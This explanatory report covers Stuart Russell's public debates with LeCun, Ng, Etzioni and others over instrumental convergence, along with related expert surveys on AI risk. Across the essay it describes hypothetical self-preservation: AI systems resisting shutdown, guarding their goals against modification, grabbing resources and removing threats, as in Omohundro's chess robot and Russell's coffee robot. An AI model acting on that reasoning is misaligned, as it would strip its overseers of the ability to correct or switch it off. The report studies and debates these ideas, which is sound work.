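# Stuart Russell's public debates with deep learning leaders over instrumental convergence

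## Who was arguing, and about what?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named it in 2012. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for it in public since 2014. His usual version is that a capable machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Several prominent researchers told him that this was wrong, or that it was true but did not matter. The best known is Yann LeCun, who built up AI research at Facebook. The fullest exchange took place in 2019, in the comments under one of LeCun's Facebook posts.

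### The vocabulary

An *agent*, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal. Chess programs and companies are both agents in this sense. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, added that it makes no difference whether the agent chooses using a neural network or a theorem prover. The agent's *objective* is the quantity its builders set it to maximise, such as games won for a chess program or, perhaps, clicks for the software that fills a social media feed. Economists use a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is for the agent.

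Russell likes to make his argument using a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical model of choice over time. It consists of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a battery that is full, low or flat. Each hour it either cleans a room, for a reward of 1, or recharges to full, for a reward of 0. Cleaning takes a full battery down to low. Cleaning on a low battery also earns a reward of 1, but half the time the battery then goes flat and the robot earns no more rewards. Otherwise the battery stays low.

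An *optimal policy* is the rule for choosing actions that yields the highest expected reward. Suppose the battery is low and three hours remain. A robot that cleans throughout can expect to clean 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 rooms. A robot that recharges first can expect 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the optimal policy is to recharge. With two hours left, the optimal policy is to clean at once, which gives 1.5 rooms, while recharging first gives only 1. The state of the battery earns no reward itself, so recharging is worthwhile only when it raises later rewards by more than the robot could have earned by cleaning during that hour.

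*Superintelligence* is Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent in this sense, because it can only play chess.

*Value alignment* means making a machine's objective match what people want, including what they did not think to state. The usual example of failure is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. Russell uses the story to criticise what he calls the *standard model* of AI, in which a person specifies an objective, such as winning a game or getting to the airport, and the machine optimises it as if it were fixed and fully known. He now regrets the word "alignment". InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported, in Ukrainian, an October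 2026 interview in which he said he first used the term in 2014. He complained that people now take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unachievable.

### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro's lecture was about a chess robot, an example he picked because it sounds harmless. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low on its utility function. He predicted that it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), appeared in a conference volume the following February. It argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro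 called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Years later, Omohundro still met angry objections, some from audience members who stood up and shouted, and he reduced the argument to one sentence. If your goal is to play good chess, and you play none once you are turned off, then you should try to stay on. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) points out that the same pattern gives a chess robot a reason to resist changes to its goal, since a robot with a new goal would play less chess. Omohundro admitted exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but he called such goals "perverse" and thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

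The one-line version of the argument doesn't explain why an arbitrary AI system would have a goal tidy enough for us to reason from. Omohundro's answer came from economics. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function is open to exploitation, because it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting fuel. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such loops in its own preferences, and so become close to the rational agent described in textbooks.

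Bostrom accepted the conclusion about intermediate goals but was less convinced by this argument for it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs, and may save itself effort. That seems right, and it weakens Omohundro's inference from "any AI" to "a maximiser". Russell does not need that inference, because his target is the standard model, in which engineers build the machine to be a maximiser.

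Later writers usually have Bostrom's statement of the idea in mind. He argued that some intermediate goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would raise an agent's chances of realising its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. For self-preservation, the agent's goal has to extend some way into the future (the vacuum cleaner with two hours left shows what happens as that condition fails), and the agent then cares about its survival "instrumentally to some degree". He thought survival might matter less to software than keeping its goal intact, because a program can make exact copies of itself and need not care which copy survives.

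He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. Most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Russell's opponents object that nobody would build a machine with a survival instinct, but neither Omohundro nor Bostrom supposed that anybody would.

The three men stated the thesis with different degrees of strength. In his lecture, Omohundro applied it to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", and Bostrom applied it to many agents and a wide range of goals. Russell said in a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. Taken literally, that is false, because a machine could have the goal of turning itself off, as in Omohundro's example. But Russell's argument requires only the weaker claim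 that almost any goal gives a machine this reason.

### Three claims that the debates merge

People on both sides have used "the instrumental convergence argument" to mean three different things. The first, which we can call the usefulness claim, is that staying in operation would help with most goals. The second, the pursuit claim, is that a machine with such a goal would therefore act to stay in operation. The third, the catastrophe claim, is that the outcome would be disastrous for human beings.

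To say that something is useful is to say that it helps achieve a goal. Anyone can check this on paper, as with the vacuum cleaner, and it would hold even if nobody built the machine.

The claim that a machine will try to prevent its own shutdown is a prediction about its behavior, and it requires three further conditions. The machine's model of the world must include its shutdown, some available action must be able to prevent it, and the machine must choose actions by their expected effect on its objective. Having been trained with an objective is not enough to meet the third condition. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research group at Utrecht University, challenged the prediction on these grounds. Its *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program with a thousand times the computing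 power would search more chess moves, but it would still not consider fending off an engineer, because that is not a chess move.

The Utrecht objection is correct about chess programs, and it usefully corrects Omohundro's more lurid sentences. But his example was a chess robot, and his definition of an intelligent system specifies actions in the world. If designers let a system plan over actions that affect power supplies, networks and people, its search space already contains ways of staying on, and the objection no longer applies. The post's author raised this reply himself. The objection therefore shows that the pursuit claim doesn't hold for all systems, but leaves open how many systems people will build for which it does hold.

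Catastrophe requires further assumptions. Bostrom asked readers to imagine a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and humans are both possible threats and made of matter it could use. Modest goals offer less protection than one would expect. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as this didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

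Bostrom hedged this part of the argument more than its reputation suggests. He wrote that it might be possible to create a situation in which the agent does best by promoting human welfare, but he worried that it would behave well only as long as doing so served its goals. He mainly considered a single superintelligence with no serious rival. He conceded that with several agents of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody yet fully understood. This concession is relevant here because one of LeCun's proposals in 2019 was to build machines solely to stop other machines.

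The *Vanity Fair* article shows how easily the claim that survival is useful to a robot gets mixed up with the claim that robots will cause a catastrophe. LeCun had told the BBC that there would be no *Terminator* scenario, because engineers would not give robots human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. Russell called this view "simply and mathematically false", in a reply preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript of the 2019 thread in which LeCun quoted the article. He argued that survival is useful even to a robot sent to fetch coffee, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Two sentences later he had the robot killing anyone who threatened it on the way, which is close to predicting catastrophe, but he did not argue for the steps between. Russell could have been right that a reason to survive does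 not have to be built in and still wrong about the killing, so LeCun could have granted the first point and kept his conclusion.

### The people

Russell works outside deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell* lists probabilistic reasoning, planning and decision-making among his subjects, along with machine learning. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that a large share of AI students have used and that taught the standard model he attacks. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He appears still to run it. DLD's *Stuart Russell*, a speaker's page with his talk at the organisation's 2026 conference in Munich, lists him as director, although CHAI's *People* lists him under faculty and names no director.

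Three of Russell's eight critics or interlocutors in this report are leaders of deep learning. LeCun developed the forerunner of the convolutional networks that made machine vision work. He was Facebook's director of AI research when he and Russell clashed in *Vanity Fair*, and its chief AI scientist by 2019. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and head of the Mila institute there, shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. In 2019 he asked LeCun to answer Russell's point, summarised the two sides, and took a position somewhere between them. Andrew Ng helped to found Google's deep learning team, Google Brain, and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he dismissed fears of superintelligence as premature in 2015. He and Russell argued without addressing each other directly, so the table below includes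 no exchange between them.

The other five come from elsewhere. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and LeCun wrote the *Scientific American* article that set off the Facebook thread. Francesca Rossi, who joined the thread, led IBM's work on AI ethics. Her research had been on constraints and preferences, closer to the symbolic tradition than to neural networks. Oren Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle when he polled fellow researchers about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* documents the poll. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, responded to it in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, works on analogy and complex systems. Steven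 Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard who has written widely on language and human progress.

Pinker took part from the start. In 2014 the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier likened the idea of AI to a religion in *The Myth Of AI*, and the website Edge.org collected responses from scientists and writers, including Pinker and Russell. The discussion was partly a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, and to the alarm that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had voiced, according to *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) by MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that shared Bostrom's concerns. Russell's response was *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He and Pinker discussed the subject again, at greater length, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020).

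| Date | Where | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Edge.org | Lanier, Pinker, Russell and others |
| 2016 | *MIT Technology Review* | Etzioni; Dafoe and Russell |
| 2017 | *Vanity Fair* | Russell, on LeCun |
| 2019 | Facebook | LeCun, Zador, Russell, Bengio, Rossi and others |
| June 2020 | Future of Life Institute podcast | Pinker and Russell |
| 2021 | Munk Debates podcast | Mitchell and Russell |

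## What did Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey show?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* cited surveys of when machines might match human abilities. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni objected that Bostrom had relied on groups such as the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the audience of a conference in Thessaloniki. He instead surveyed fellows of the AAAI, a scholarly society that gives the title to researchers with a long record of significant work in AI.

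In early March 2016 the society sent 193 fellows an anonymous survey on his behalf. It had one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", preceded by Bostrom's definition of the term. Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied over the next week or so.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
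| Never | 25% | 20 |

### From "more than 25 years" to "no threat"

Etzioni published the results in September. He combined the last two rows, a total of 74 of the 80 fellows (92.5 percent), and wrote that for them superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline said that experts do not think superintelligence is a threat. That conclusion assumes that a danger more than 25 years away is no threat, which Etzioni never argued.

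Etzioni claimed less in the body of his article than the headline suggested. He counted "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI, and concluded only that the data did not support predictions that it would arrive within the foreseeable future. He also admitted that survey results depend heavily on phrasing and on who takes part. By November 2019, when AI Impacts looked the article up, the magazine had changed the headline to *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, although the web address still contained the old wording. The new headline is milder but is still about a threat, whereas Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive.

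The question was imprecise even about dates. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same answer as the one who commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Fellows also couldn't express uncertainty in their answers. Suppose a fellow thought there was a 30 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041, and a 20 percent chance that it would go badly if it came. This fellow sees a 6 percent chance of disaster within Etzioni's own horizon. But since a later date is more likely, the fellow would naturally answer "more than 25 years", and under Etzioni's interpretation would count as an expert who sees no threat.

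In the article, only the fellows' written comments show directly what they thought about the danger. One called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI. Forty-four of the 80 gave their names, including Geoffrey Hinton and Russell's co-author Peter Norvig, but Etzioni did not report whether any of them considered superintelligence dangerous.

### The reply and the apology

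Russell was one of the 54 respondents who had answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe protested in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's response. His case shows that someone can expect a late date and still see a threat, but it does not show how many of the other 53 shared his worries.

Their central complaint was that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. By his logic, they wrote, we should also ignore climate change. They suggested that he could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since 60 of the 80 fellows had given some date. As a parody this works well, because it overreads the data about as badly as the original did. (Expecting something to happen is not the same as thinking it inevitable.)

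They also denied that Bostrom's case depended on an early date. He had written in the book that he was not arguing that AI was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and he thought the experts in his own surveys put too little weight on late dates. Two advocates of safety research had said much the same in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to, but wanted safety research to start early because they thought it would probably take several decades.

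Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this argument nonsense. They compared it to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity, and noted that Bostrom had written enthusiastically about what humanity could do if it succeeded in controlling AI.

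Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, appears below their article in MIT Technology Review. He was "delighted" that they agreed on three matters. One was that scientists should avoid personal attacks, and he apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. Another was that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The third, he said, was that both sides wanted to use data to assess claims about AI risk, and he added that his article had offered unique data. It is odd to call this an agreement, since Dafoe and Russell had objected that his data were about something else.

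Etzioni left their differences over the details for time to settle. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, called the response constructive, and the apology was gracious. But Etzioni did not defend the inference they had attacked, from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

### Was Bostrom's survey any better?

Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right people the right question. They said that he had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

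In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report polling four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance of such a machine existing. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

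| Group | Invited | Replied | Even odds by (median) | "On balance bad" (mean) | "Extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
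| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers replied, and they supplied about a sixth of the responses. More than two thirds came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and those groups were also the most pessimistic. The paper's summary figure, a chance of about one in three that things turn out badly, therefore depends heavily on their answers. The most cited researchers put that chance at 21 percent and the chance of a good outcome at 60 percent.

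The averages in the paper do not establish that "more than half" saw at least a 15 percent chance, though the claim may be true. If 20 of the 29 had answered 5 percent and the other nine 57 percent, the average would still be 21 percent, even though fewer than a third of the group answered above 15. Müller and Bostrom put their raw data online, so Dafoe and Russell could have counted the individual answers. If they meant the most cited group, as the passage suggests, the claim requires only 15 people to have answered 15 percent or more.

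Non-response may also have skewed Müller and Bostrom's results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 17 of the most cited researchers who had not replied to answer. Two did, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the typical respondent in that group. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that two extra replies were too few to settle the question.

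Etzioni had a better sample of senior researchers than Bostrom did. Nearly three times as many responded, and his response rate was higher. Dafoe and Russell called his survey "inferior", which is a fair description of its question but not of its sample. Etzioni was less fair when he complained that Bostrom had not provided response rates or the wording of questions, since Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both.

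The surveys mostly agree on timing, as Dafoe and Russell said. The median answer among the most cited researchers was even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and then even odds of superintelligence within another 30 years. Anyone who held those views in 2016 would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years". The surveys agree less on how many researchers think it will never happen. A quarter of Etzioni's fellows said that superintelligence would never come, while only seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said there would never be even odds of high-level machine intelligence. Superintelligence is harder to achieve, which may explain much of the gap, and refusals like Dreyfus's may explain some more. Even so, Dafoe and Russell's description, "entirely consistent", is too strong.

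### Did Etzioni answer Bostrom?

Bostrom's argument is about what a superintelligent machine would have reason to do, and it does not depend on when the machine is built. If a machine with a slightly wrong objective would have reason to gather resources and remove threats, that is true whether it is built in 2030 or 2100. A later arrival would give people more time to prepare. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the risk comes from "deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", which Etzioni's article did not discuss. In this exchange, neither side discussed whether such a machine would resist being switched off.

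Etzioni could have defended himself better than he did. Müller and Bostrom ended their paper by saying that experts think superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades and may well be bad for humanity, and that this "should be reason enough to do research". Bostrom had therefore used expert opinion about timing to support his case, at least in that paper, and it was reasonable for an opponent to consult other experts. Press coverage had been more sensational. Etzioni quoted a *Newsweek* headline that began "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming". The fellows' answers are good evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon. He also had other grounds for expecting a long wait. Inverse, which interviewed him, reported that he had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. Eight thousand teams competed, and none scored above 60 percent,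 even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

If Etzioni had claimed only that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, Russell could hardly have objected, because he had given that answer himself. But Müller and Bostrom had a second argument, which did not depend on dates and which Etzioni's survey does not address. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

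### What researchers said when someone asked about danger

The question dates back to at least the early 1970s, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom quote his summary that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

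Dafoe worked on a new survey in the year of the dispute. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists him as a collaborator of Katja Grace and John Salvatier, who ran the survey. They contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 responded, according to the blog Slate Star Codex, which described the respondents as more representative of the field than Bostrom's. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20 percent chance to an extremely good one.

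Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey on a much larger scale in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent again put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

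The answers about dates give a reason to distrust all surveys of this kind, including Etzioni's, because they varied with how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which they saw even odds of machines outperforming people at every task, and they put it about 17 years away. Others gave the probability for a fixed set of years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years.

Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument, which they summarised from his 2014 writing, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

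The argument they rated is about badly specified objectives, but another question came closer to instrumental convergence. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. One trait was that they would "take actions to attain power", and it was the only one the median respondent gave less than an even chance. That is some evidence that researchers who accept Russell's worry about objectives are less sure that machines will seek power, although Grace and colleagues stress that opinions on every trait varied widely. Fifty-five percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came almost entirely, or to a large extent, from misunderstanding AI research, which also gives Etzioni some support.

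Surveys of other groups have produced a wide range of figures. Grace and colleagues cite one by Karger and colleagues (2023), which surveyed 88 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 59 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. The AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent.

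More recent polls suggest greater alarm, though their questions differ. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a catastrophe could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace's team asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about the future, and 35 percent chose a slower one.

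### Dietterich's objection

Dafoe and Russell had faulted Etzioni for failing to ask about danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, thought Grace's team had made the opposite mistake. He was among the roughly 20,000 researchers they invited in 2023, but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answers to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

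Dietterich is right about the question on good and bad outcomes, which, like Müller and Bostrom's, told people to assume that such machines would exist. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will ever exist, and a 5 percent chance of extinction if they do, should put the overall risk from them at 0.5 percent. However, Grace's team also asked directly how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, without telling anyone to assume such machines would exist, and the median answer was still 5 percent. This answers the objection about the assumption but not van Erven's, and mentioning extinction in a question may itself prompt people to take the possibility more seriously.

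Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, since only 15 percent of those invited did so. Grace answers in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction.

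Dietterich's remaining complaint was that few respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace largely concedes this and says people should treat the numbers as rough guesses. She defends the survey for the more modest purpose of checking a common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax. But about a thousand of the researchers who answered in 2023 put the chance of an outcome that bad at one in ten or higher.

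## Was it too early to worry?

A researcher can grant that superintelligent machines might be disastrous and still think it pointless to work on the problem now. In these debates the word "premature" covers three separate claims. The first is that superhuman AI is many decades or centuries away. The second is that nobody can do anything useful about such a machine's safety until someone knows how it will work. The third is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI does already. Each could be true without the others. For example, there could be useful safety work to do today on a machine that is a century away, or none on a machine that is only ten years away.

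### Overpopulation on Mars

In a 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng gave the best-known version of the argument that it was too early to worry. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overcrowding might be a pressing problem once people had colonised the planet, hundreds of years in the future, but it was not yet productive to work on it. He guessed that evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he was more worried about machines displacing workers.

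Ng expected a long wait because translation programs had by then read far more Chinese and English text than anyone could in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His observation was correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an inefficient method may still reach human level with enough data and computing power. Etzioni allowed for this possibility in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview about the language model OpenAI had released that year. He said that the model did not learn as people do, but compared this to the difference between a Boeing 747 and a bird.

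The contributors to Edge.org's "The Myth of AI" had made similar points in 2014. Lee Smolin, a physicist, complained that the worriers seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Russell partly agreed. In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, he listed "blunt applications of Moore's law" among the unconvincing arguments for concern, but said that many contributors were answering those arguments and ignoring the better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom.

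Russell's main reply to the claim that the danger was distant, made in *Human Compatible* (2019), was that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He noted that NASA was already working on defences, though it knew of no asteroid that posed a significant risk in the next hundred years.

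At the time, MIRI quoted median estimates from the most cited AI researchers of a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. If making such machines safe takes 20 years of work, and the chance of their arrival rises steadily between those two dates, a project begun in 2014 has about a 25 percent chance of finishing too late, and one begun in 2024 has about a 41 percent chance. So even someone who thought human-level AI was probably 36 years away had a reason to start at once.

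However, the calculation assumes that a year of work in 2014 was as useful as a year of work in 2024, which Ng denied. The asteroid comparison has the same weakness. Astronomers know what an asteroid is, can calculate its path, and can practise deflecting a harmless one, as NASA did in 2022, whereas AI researchers in 2015 had no harmless superintelligence to practise on.

Russell also thought that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, Russell suggested imagining a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what we would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. This is a fair response to the idea that the whole matter is hypothetical. It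 is a weaker response to Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work productively on evil AI, because life-support engineers already know what a human body needs.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite historical example comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the proton, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk in London, and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction.

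Russell told the story on Edge.org in answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that a breakthrough might come centuries after being declared impossible. He and Dafoe told it again in MIT Technology Review, and it opens and supports the argument of *Human Compatible*. In that book, Russell criticized the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project whose first report said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He likened this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

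The story is a good warning against expert certainty, but it is a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong. *Human Compatible* also describes experts who were too optimistic. In 1956 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI got its name, thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. When Russell wrote his book, more than 60 years later, researchers were still working on all of them. Experts have been confidently wrong in both directions, so Rutherford's mistake is a reason not to rule out an early date, but it gives no reason to expect one.

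Russell also overstates what Szilard had achieved when he writes that the problem went from "impossible to essentially solved" in under a day. Szilard had an idea but did not yet know an element in which it would work. According to *Of Myths and Moonshine* itself, he demonstrated the fission of uranium by neutrons in March 1939, five and a half years later.

The analogy is also awkward for Russell. In 1932, before anyone had thought of a chain reaction, even a far-sighted physicist could probably have done very little about reactor safety, because control rods respond to a particular mechanism. The example counts against people who were sure that superhuman AI was centuries away, but it gives some support to people who said that safety work has to wait for a design.

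### The sex of angels

LeCun was among those who thought it was too early to worry. He wrote in 2019 that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous machines of any real intelligence, he and Russell were "arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbial example of a pointless theological dispute. The remark is in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

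Russell called this a very weak argument. He replied that the worry about intermediate goals applies to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, and that we do not need to know how a future system will do this to see that it would be a problem.

Engineers routinely reason this way. They know that any heat engine must waste some heat, whatever fuel it burns, because this follows from what a heat engine is. Russell's conclusion is meant to follow in the same way from what an optimiser is, so it depends on the assumption that future machines will be optimisers with fixed objectives. LeCun disputed that assumption, answering that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carries out its task without regard to that objective.

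That was a good reply about the systems of 2019 but a weaker one about the machines in dispute, because LeCun had his own idea of how they would work. In the same thread he wrote that autonomous systems would have an objective, that part of it would need to be trainable, and that he had been saying so in talks for several years. This was at least a hint of a design, and it was enough for Russell to ask what would happen if the objective were wrong. Bengio agreed with LeCun that there were many unknowns about the strengths and weaknesses of future AI, but thought it "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

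Russell's reply does not fully answer LeCun's objection. Engineers can learn what to avoid from an argument that covers every possible design, but not much about how to build the alternative.

### The charge of distraction

Lanier made the most developed case that fears of superintelligence distract people. He imagined a small, cheap drone that anyone could print at home and send out to kill. Such drones would be just as deadly whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent them, so he thought society should worry about the drones. In his view, talk of rogue AI let technologists avoid an uncomfortable political problem and also hid the people on whom AI depends. Translation software relies on fresh examples from millions of human translators, and the companies that present it as a freestanding intelligence do not pay them.

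Lanier's point about translators does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible, but his point about drones is weaker. MIRI objected that the drone argument was like saying humans rule the planet because of their hands rather than their intelligence. A clever enough opponent could find a weapon that nobody had thought to ban. Lanier answered that no existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones "for the time being", which makes his argument about distraction depend on the claim that such AI is far off.

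In 2020 Etzioni wrote that AI eschatology "without empirical canaries" distracted people from existing issues, such as the effect of AI on jobs and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. By "canaries" he meant early warnings, after the birds that miners once took underground to detect bad air. By that reasoning, the worry would no longer be a distraction if such warnings appeared.

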